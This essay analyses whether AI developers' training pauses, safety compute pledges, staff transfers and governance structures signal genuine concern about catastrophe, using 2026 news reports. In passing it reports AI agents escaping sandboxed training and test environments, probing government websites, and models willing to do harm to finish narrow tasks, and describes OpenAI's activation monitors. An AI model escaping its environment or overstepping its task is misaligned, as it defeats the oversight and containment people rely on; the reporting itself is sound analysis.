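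OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that Astra might have crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that Astra had played no part in the hack. The evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own tests, so the company could have kept quiet about it for a while. The measures it took because of Astra therefore reveal more about its beliefs than those it took because of the hack, which everyone knew about, but outsiders can't fully separate the two. OpenAI stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but a company embarrassed by a breach would probably say that anyway.

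OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It didn't disclose the amount of the cost, the size of the postponed run, or the run's original start date. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had given up some of its lead, but they couldn't tell how much.

The September pause began with a smaller incident on September 20, when an agent working on an information search got around the network restrictions in its training environment and reached a public chatbot outside. 刘 reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, testing them, and running them with tools. The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service for outside programmers. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which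 the escape had happened and planned to start a new one.

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

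OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1, after a pause of at most 11 days. By then it had barred its frontier training runs from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which exposed several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's September announcement might have credited the company with a sacrifice it was no longer making.

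### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In August, four days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training by September 2. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models got out of badly configured test environments. 刘 reported that it then froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and suspended nonessential training.

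On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that it was doing so because it had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, and it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

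*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out that customers could keep using Anthropic's existing models. The company therefore lost no sales immediately. The cost would come later in 2027, if a rival released a better model while Anthropic's was still in training.

The delay had two stated purposes: protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. Weights are the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to copy the model. Any company would want to protect something so valuable, whether or not its leaders feared a catastrophe. Improving alignment is more directly related to that fear, but customers also prefer a model that does what they ask.

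As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer control its models. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the offer would give humanity only 84 more days. In the autumn he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and that the driver should stop the car.

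The 84 days overstate the delay, as Häggström intended, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. If the new model would make their research 30% faster, 14 days of work with the previous model would take about 10.8 days with the new one. Each wait then delays Anthropic by 3.2 days, or 19 days over six generations. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is seven days per generation and 42 in total. The delay therefore grows as models get better at AI research, and so does the temptation to break the promise. Outsiders can't see which model a researcher is using, although evaluators working inside the company might be able to check.

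A small sacrifice can still separate worried developers from unworried ones if the reward for making it is also small. The two developers in the delay example put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 1%, and each would lose $100 billion if it happened. Suppose a six-week delay costs $600 million and removes 5% of the risk. The worried developer values that reduction at $1 billion, so it delays even without a reward. The unworried one values it at $50 million and delays only if the reward is at least $550 million. Häggström may be right that pausing for six weeks or 14 days would do very little to prevent a disaster, but the people who chose those pauses may still have feared one.

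### With and without an incident

| | What stopped | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | RL on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on August 18 |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training, testing and tool use of the latest models | An agent's escape from its training environment | At most 11 days |
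| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of the next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks |
| **Anthropic's waiting period** | Use of a new model in capabilities research | Preventing full recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model |

After a public hack, a company has reasons to stop training that are unrelated to catastrophic risk. It has to find the vulnerability before another model exploits it, and it wants to avoid the legal trouble a second hack could bring. Perhaps 95% of developers worried about catastrophe would pause, and 75% of unworried ones. An observer who started at even odds should then raise the probability that the developer is worried to only about 56%. Anthropic also paused some training after its own incidents, as one would expect if worried and unworried companies respond to hacks in much the same way.

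OpenAI's September pause is slightly better evidence of worry than the two weeks of RL it gave up in August. The escape was mild, OpenAI's monitoring caught it quickly, and a company that wasn't worried might have fixed the filter and carried on. But OpenAI announced the pause on a day when it was already in trouble over the government websites, so it had a lot to gain from looking careful.

Fewer developers, worried or unworried, would pause without an incident. If 30% of worried developers and 5% of unworried ones would, a pause raises the probability of worry from 50% to about 86%. All these percentages are guesses. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates of pausing, which is 6 to 1 without an incident and less than 1.3 to 1 after a public hack.

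Anthropic was under some pressure in November, however. Several safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). An unworried company might delay a model to placate its critics, particularly if it hoped to keep hiring some of them, so the 5% figure may be too low.

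### Other reasons to stop

A company short of computing power gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers. Suppose a run would occupy 200,000 chips and each could earn $3 an hour from customers. Over a six-week delay, the chips would earn about $605 million, roughly the cost of one late model in the lead-time example. No public evidence rules out a chip shortage as Anthropic's reason for pausing, but a shortage explains OpenAI's pauses less well. A company that was only short of chips would have no reason to stop its models from using tools, and would be unlikely to discard a partly finished training run.

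OpenAI might have been glad to abandon the September run if the model was turning out badly. The run was disappointing in one sense, because the agent escaped even though its training already penalized this kind of escape. Three days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. Anthropic's pretraining run hadn't started, so its results can't have been the reason for the pause, but poor results from small experiments could have led its researchers to revise the design.

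A natural gap between training runs is the hardest explanation to dismiss for Anthropic's pause. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that the company may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that a whistleblower would expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. That is a good argument against an outright lie, especially now that shareholders could sue over one, but it is less persuasive if the November date was never firm. Large technical projects often run late, and Anthropic could truthfully have announced a move from November to January even if it would not have been ready until late December.

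Suppose that 12% of the developers that wouldn't delay training for safety have a gap in their schedule anyway and announce it as a safety measure. The share of worried developers announcing a delay rises from 30% to 38.4%, and the share of unworried ones from 5% to 16.4%. An observer who sees an announcement would then put the probability that the developer is worried at 70% instead of 86%. Dated training schedules from October and records of what the chips were used for in December would help to show whether the delay was for safety.

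**Political timing.** Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing federal legislation, and another commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress was seated. Amodei is open about wanting to make an impression, describing Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". Politics could easily explain why he published on November 30, but it explains the delay itself less well. He could have proposed the same law without giving up six weeks, though fewer people might have taken him seriously.

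OpenAI's political motives are less clear. It told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra's release. In September it needed to reassure federal agencies, but President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a company trying only to please him might have fixed its network quietly.

As Karpf noted, Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and a leader might want every company to slow down because it would stay ahead. That motive explains the call for joint restraint better than it explains the delay in November, which slowed only Anthropic. But RogerDearnaley, in a comment on the same post, estimates that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had already slowed it by about as much. If so, Anthropic's delay may have done little more than return the two companies to their relative positions in the summer.

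### Why the shares rose

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion the previous evening, the rise added $105 billion to its value. If the news of the delay caused the rise, shareholders gained on net from the delay. The $105 billion is about 190 times the $550 million that would persuade the unworried developer in the six-week example to delay. Any company that foresaw such a reward would have announced a delay, whatever its leaders thought about catastrophe.

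But a rise after an announcement is poor evidence that the announcement caused it. Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much news moved a share price. They work out how the shares normally move with the market, use that to estimate the movement expected that day, and subtract it from the actual movement. Suppose the market rose by 1% and Anthropic's shares usually moved twice as far as the market. Investors should have expected a 2% rise, so only the remaining 5 percentage points, or $75 billion, would need another explanation.

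Anthropic's shares had been trading only since November 19, which gives five close-to-close daily returns before the announcement. Event studies commonly use a hundred or more. Five are too few to judge with much confidence how the shares normally move or how large a jump is unusual. If their daily changes had a standard deviation of 5%, the shares would rise or fall by at least 7% on about one day in six, even without an announcement.

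The opening price also reflected everything else investors had learned since Friday. Rumors spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, but an investor who believed them might have bought shares because the company's technology seemed more powerful than expected. An event study would need prices from the minutes before and after Amodei's essay appeared, including any trading before the market opened. It would also need to follow the shares for at least a few days, since investors often reconsider a jump at the opening.

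Even with precise timing, the study would measure the effect of the whole essay, because Amodei announced tighter security, staff moves and a proposed law along with the delay. Investors might have liked the security and disliked the delay, or expected the law to burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. The price change also reflects only how the news differed from what investors expected. If they had feared a three-month delay, the shares could rise on news of a six-week delay, even though it would reduce profits. Isolating the effect of the delay would require comparing the actual price with the price if Anthropic had started training in November and published the rest of the essay unchanged. Nobody can observe that second price, but the reaction to a future delay announced on its own would be a reasonable substitute.

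The lost lead could still be a loss to Anthropic's leaders even if the delay did raise the share price. Amodei thinks his race to the top works best when Anthropic is ahead, so he may value six weeks of lead for reasons shareholders don't consider. He concedes that it still works when Anthropic is behind, though less powerfully, so the loss is partial. Investors may also have misjudged the delay's commercial effects. They reacted within minutes, but those effects will appear over the next year or two, when outsiders can see whether Anthropic's next model came out before or after its competitors'.

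What we can infer from the delay about the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders also depends on the reaction they expected when they made the decision, which may have been quite different from the one they got. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares on November 19 and announced the delay 11 days later. If its leaders had already decided on the delay and expected it to raise the share price by 7%, they could have announced it before the sale and raised up to $5.7 billion more. Perhaps they hadn't decided yet, or lawyers had advised them to say as little as possible before the sale. Or they may have expected investors to dislike the news, in which case they thought they were making a sacrifice.

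## Shares of staff and computing power given to safety

The share of staff and computing power (compute) that a developer gives to safety looks like an unusually good signal. It can take any value, so it avoids the problem Spence described, where the only available signals are too small or too large. Unlike a training pause, which ends after a few weeks, it has to be decided again and again, so a developer that loses interest in safety can't rely on what it allocated two years ago. It also competes with product work, because a chip running a safety experiment could be training a model or serving customers instead.

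The share a developer gives to safety could show how worried it is about catastrophe. Suppose each 1% of a company's compute costs $200 million a year. The first percentage point it spends on safety removes 10% of the risk of catastrophe, and each further point removes four-fifths as much as the one before. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion, as in the delay example. The developer keeps adding points while the next one is worth at least $200 million to it.

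| Private risk belief | Expected loss | The next point must remove at least | Share the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1bn | 20% of the risk | 0% |
| 5% | $5bn | 4% | 5% |
| 10% | $10bn | 2% | 8% |
| 20% | $20bn | 1% | 11% |

However, an observer can infer a developer's belief from the share only if they know how useful the developer thinks safety research is. If the developer in the last row thought each point removed half as much risk, it would choose 8%, the same share as a developer half as worried. A developer that thought the research was useless would give it nothing, however worried it was.

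A worried developer might also plan to devote most of its safety compute later. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic's conduct points to a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Suppose two companies' compute doubles every year for four years. One devotes 10% to safety every year, while the other devotes 2% for three years and 50% in the fourth. The second devotes about 28% of its four-year total to safety, but until the fourth year it looks much less worried than the first. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, so the large final increase in safety compute may never happen.

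### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company warned that AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction, and announced a new team to work out how to control it. It promised that over four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. The post also advertised jobs, so OpenAI could gain much of the reputational benefit immediately, by attracting recruits, while providing the compute over four years.

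The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six sources who said the team never received close to 20%. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

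It is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, a team receiving 1–2% was on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem rather than to the team, and expected many teams to contribute.

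The refusals are better evidence than the percentage because they suggest how OpenAI's leaders ranked the team's work against other projects that needed the same chips, and they don't depend on how anyone reads the pledge. But they don't show how likely the leaders thought a catastrophe was. An executive could have feared superintelligence but thought it too distant to justify giving the team chips in 2023, although OpenAI had written that it could arrive within the decade.

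Outsiders couldn't tell how little computing power the team was getting until insiders talked to a reporter, so the promise did little to constrain OpenAI. Those insiders stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

### A percentage of what?

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the share of its compute given to safety would have shrunk as its total compute grew, because the company promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If that compute was 100 units, the pledge was worth 20 units, which would be only 1% of OpenAI's total after twentyfold growth to 2,000 units. The table assumes steady growth over the four years and compares two readings of the pledge.

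| Years after the pledge | Total compute | Share if safety gets 20 units | Share if safety gets 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 211 | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 447 | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 946 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1% | 0.25% |

Twentyfold growth may be an underestimate. By spring 2026 OpenAI had secured more than 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. If it had secured less than half a gigawatt by July 2023, its total had grown more than twentyfold by spring 2026, with over a year of the pledge left.

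The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", without the words "to date". A reader could easily take that to mean a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027. In the example, that would be 400 units at the end of the fourth year instead of 20, so OpenAI might have received credit for a sacrifice twenty times as large as the one it promised.

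A similar confusion arose in August 2026, when OpenAI described how it had expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face hack. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, where inference means running a model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the extra compute as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

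The true share depends on how much of its compute OpenAI monitors. The requirement covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, plus all tool use by Astra. If a company uses 100 units of compute and monitors 30 units of inference, monitoring adds 6 units, or 5.7% of the new total of 106. Even if it monitored all 100 units, monitoring would add 20, or a sixth of the new total.

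Unlike the 2023 pledge, the cost of monitoring grows automatically as OpenAI runs its models more, and the company bears it directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research. But if OpenAI found a way to do the same monitoring with half the compute, the share of compute it gives to safety would fall without the company being any less careful. As with the training pauses, the hack also gave OpenAI enough reason to act, whatever it believed about catastrophe.

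OpenAI also disclosed that it was moving safety and alignment work first as it moved research onto more secure systems. That is a notable change from refusing the Superalignment team's requests. But OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned training run, so moving safety work first may have been the quickest way to get back to building models.

### Anthropic's transfers

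According to Nolan, Amodei recently said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months. Most came from the teams responsible for pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning, and they were to stay in their new roles indefinitely. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It announced this along with the delay to its next training run.

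If "dozens" means 50, the two transfers together involve about 150 people, or 3% of Anthropic's staff. This assumes about 5,000 employees, a number estimated from revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous year (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Dividing the revenue for those nine months by $6.6 million gives about 5,000 employees, and including the missing quarter would raise the estimate somewhat.

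However, the 3% understates what Anthropic gave up, because most of those 5,000 employees couldn't train a model. If 1,000 of them worked on building models, Anthropic gave up 15% of that group.

Some employees already worked on safety, so these numbers measure a change in the safety share. A change can be more informative than a total, because a company can inflate its total by defining safety work broadly. Amodei named the teams that were losing people, and colleagues on those teams would notice if nobody left.

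Anthropic may have given up less than usual by making the transfers, because people who prepare pretraining runs have less to do when the next run is at least six weeks away. Outsiders will learn more from where those people are working a few months after that run starts, since "indefinitely" sets no minimum period and a company can quietly move staff back.

Anthropic also had problems to fix. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed that summer's hacking incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A company selling agents to banks would put engineers on those problems even if it weren't worried about extinction, but it would be less likely to move well over 100 people, including senior leaders, with no end date. The transfers are therefore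 fairly good evidence of worry, and better evidence than OpenAI's pledge, although Anthropic was also trying to win back its critics at the time.

The transferred staff will need computing power. Fried put Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion, which suggests that its largest sacrifices would be in computing power. If the transferred staff received little of it, they could end up in the same position as the Superalignment team.

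### Ways to raise the number

A developer can most easily raise its safety share by relabeling existing work. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the Superalignment team. Counting everyone on the new team as additional safety staff would therefore have overstated how much OpenAI had changed.

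Relabelling can also make a company look worse than it is. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm after the resignations. The team's headcount fell to zero, even if some former members continued the same experiments. The label "safety" is also loosely defined. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

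A company's safety share can also include work that it would pay for anyway. On its *Alignment* page, Anthropic describes a team that studies the risks of AI models but also trains Claude to be helpful and develops its personality as an assistant. Customers pay for both helpfulness and personality. Other safety work addresses only one kind of catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company was hiring analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A developer could fear such misuse while dismissing the risk of losing control of its models.

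A company of 5,000 people might have 100 who study how to keep control of very powerful AI, 150 who prevent misuse, 250 who protect its systems and 200 who train its models to behave well. It could truthfully report a safety share of 2% by counting only the first group, or 14% by counting all four. But a company unworried about catastrophe might still employ nearly all of the other 600 to satisfy customers, avoid lawsuits and keep out thieves. Outsiders would learn more about the company's beliefs from the size of the first group, whose work has no obvious commercial benefit.

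A company can fund safety research and ignore the results. Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike complained Superalignment had lacked both resources and a say over OpenAI's work. Giving a safety team authority may reveal more about a developer's beliefs than giving it money, since worried and unworried developers alike might pay for research papers. If a safety team with the power to stop a release used it one time in five, and each delay cost $6 billion, that power would cost the company an average of $1.2 billion per release. A worried developer might consider that a low price, while an unworried one would expect to get nothing for it.

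### Who does the counting

| Figure | Share of what | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years | OpenAI, in advance |
| Superalignment's compute: 1–2% | OpenAI's compute | The New Yorker, according to Tech Brew |
| OpenAI's monitoring: about 20% | The inference compute it monitors | OpenAI's own estimate |
| Anthropic's transfers: about 3% | All employees | Amodei gave the number of people; the total is an estimate from revenue |

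These figures count different things, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic gives a larger share of its resources to safety. The only figure from outside the companies, 1–2%, is also the lowest. It may be too low, because reporters tend to hear from people with grievances, but the gap between 1–2% and 20% is too wide for that alone to explain.

An auditor inside the company could settle much of this by checking which teams used which chips over a quarter. Amodei wants the law to require independent auditors with access similar to an employee's. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, he wrote that the public can't easily believe companies' own statements about safety without such auditors. His own figure of more than 100 employees is one of those statements.

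### Resignations

Employees can also send costly signals by leaving. When Kahn wrote in 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused would lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), and OpenAI could take back the shares of anyone who signed and then spoke out. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company began changing the paperwork.

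Under such terms, refusing to sign reveals more than resigning does. Someone with $2 million in vested shares who refuses expects to lose them in exchange for the freedom to speak, and a person leaving for a better-paid job has no reason to do that. The terms also made silence uninformative, because a former employee who said nothing might have been content or protecting the shares.

A resignation may reveal distrust of a company's leaders rather than a belief about the odds of catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI, said he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. A researcher who quits a careless company might put the risk lower (say, 5%) than one who stays at a company that seems careful (say, 20%).

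Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic's pretraining team in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Both were plainly worried, but only Coxon left. Staying at an AI company, like building AI, therefore doesn't show that someone is unworried.

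Coxon and Hubinger were also describing their colleagues. Coxon had little reason by then to flatter Anthropic, and Hubinger said much the same while still working there. Their statements are better evidence than a press release would be that fear is common inside the company, but they don't show how much that fear affects its decisions.

A single resignation reveals little about the employer. Suppose 2% of safety researchers at a worried company quit in protest each year, and 10% at an unworried one. With 50 such researchers, the worried company has a 64% chance of losing at least one in a year, and the unworried company is almost certain to lose one. An observer who starts at even odds and learns only that at least one researcher quit should lower the probability that the company is worried to about 39%.

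A wave of departures should count for more than a single one. By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). But the departures weren't independent, since people follow colleagues they admire and OpenAI had just broken up one of the main teams. Departures can also change how a company divides its resources. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

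## Charters, trusts and voting control

Executives can reverse a decision to move staff to safety work. A company can make its caution harder to reverse by giving someone else power over its executives. It might write a public purpose into its charter (the founding document it files with a state), let outside trustees choose its directors, or give most of the votes to people it expects to resist shareholders. Many of these arrangements constrain the company less than they seem to.

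How binding an arrangement is depends on who can change it, who can enforce it, and what the founders lose if someone uses it. A gambler who gives their bank card to a friend is bound only if the gambler can't simply demand it back, the friend is willing to refuse, and the gambler has no other card.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's main business. Directors of an ordinary company are supposed to serve its stockholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, gives the company's public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the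 long-term benefit of humanity.

The law gives directors wide discretion. They may delay a profitable model for humanity's sake or release it, because the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Stockholders would struggle to show that a delay broke any duty. Courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

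Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, however much a catastrophe would harm other people, and most stockholders bought their shares to make money. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a fairly wealthy individual could qualify.

Public benefit corporation status is also fairly easy to drop. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only its board's approval and an ordinary majority of stockholder votes to do so, unless its charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up the status in 2024 without announcing it. A developer that isn't worried about catastrophic risk could adopt the status for the goodwill and lose almost nothing, so the status alone is very weak evidence of worry.

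### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who elect four of its seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. They may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they don't lose a fortune if the directors they elected block a lucrative release.

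The trustees' power is indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a training run, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors might not act in time.

The trust has not always used its power to appoint a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by early October. For those five months or so, while Anthropic was preparing the largest share sale in history, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

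Who can change the trust is less clear. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. But loops found no such provision in Anthropic's charter from before the share sale. That charter required the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of stockholders, to turn the trust's special share into ordinary stock. The power to override the trust was therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Its terms were still secret four days before the October filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Outsiders can't give Anthropic much credit for terms they haven't seen, even if those terms bind the company.

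Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on limited matters. The trust's power does not expire, but that guarantees little if the people it is meant to restrain can vote to override it.

Enforcement has a similar weakness. By earlier accounts, Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Anthropic created the trust partly to protect its mission from those stockholders' financial interests. Members of the public have no right to enforce the agreement.

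The founders could lose a great deal if the trustees used their power, because the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei. Whether they would dismiss him over a catastrophic risk depends on what the trustees believe. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October: the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% might act quickly on an accounting scandal but do nothing about a dangerous training run, so a founder who wasn't worried about catastrophe would have little to fear from them.

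The founders also have some contact with the selection of trustees. The trustees must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing a new one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee. The advance notice gives her a chance to object to an appointment, but not a veto.

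### The founders' share and the pledges

The share sale gave Anthropic's founders new voting power through a company owned by seven co-founders. The company holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The share has no claim on profits, and selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute it. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

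Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. If only three founders remained, two of them could decide the vote. Founder control ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so outsiders would need several years to replace it.

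A founder who expects to pause training one day has a good reason to want this share, because shareholders facing a six-month pause might otherwise try to elect directors who would end it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprinted Reuters article, quotes the filing as calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and describes the arrangement as insulating them from market forces.

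However, the trust already elects a majority of the board, so public shareholders could not have taken over the board even without the founders' share. The share probably makes it harder for public shareholders to dismantle the trust. If that were its only purpose, Anthropic could have given the founders a veto over changes to the trust and let ordinary stockholders elect the other three directors.

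Founders who don't fear catastrophe also like to keep control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Few of them are likely to have chosen this structure because of catastrophic risk, so the founders' share is little evidence that they worry about it.

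The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledges total about $112 billion. They are some evidence that the founders aren't building AI mainly to get rich, which makes it more plausible that they would give up revenue for some other goal. But the pledges reveal little about the founders' beliefs about catastrophic risk, because someone who cared only about curing malaria might make the same pledge.

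Founders also still own the shares they have pledged until they transfer them. A founder who broke the pledge would look bad, but nobody else could claim the shares without a legally enforceable agreement. Because the Class F votes don't depend on how much stock the founders own, they can give away almost all of it without losing control. In companies where each founder's shares carry extra votes, founders who give shares away usually give up those votes too.

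The pledges change what a later sacrifice would reveal about a founder's beliefs. Each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, so a delay that cost the company $6 billion would reduce each founder's stake by about $85 million. If the founder is going to give away 80% of the stake, only about $17 million of that loss would come from money they planned to keep. The smaller personal loss makes it easier for a worried founder to delay, but also for an unworried one who wants to be admired. The pledge makes no difference to a founder who values a dollar for charity as much as a dollar of their own.

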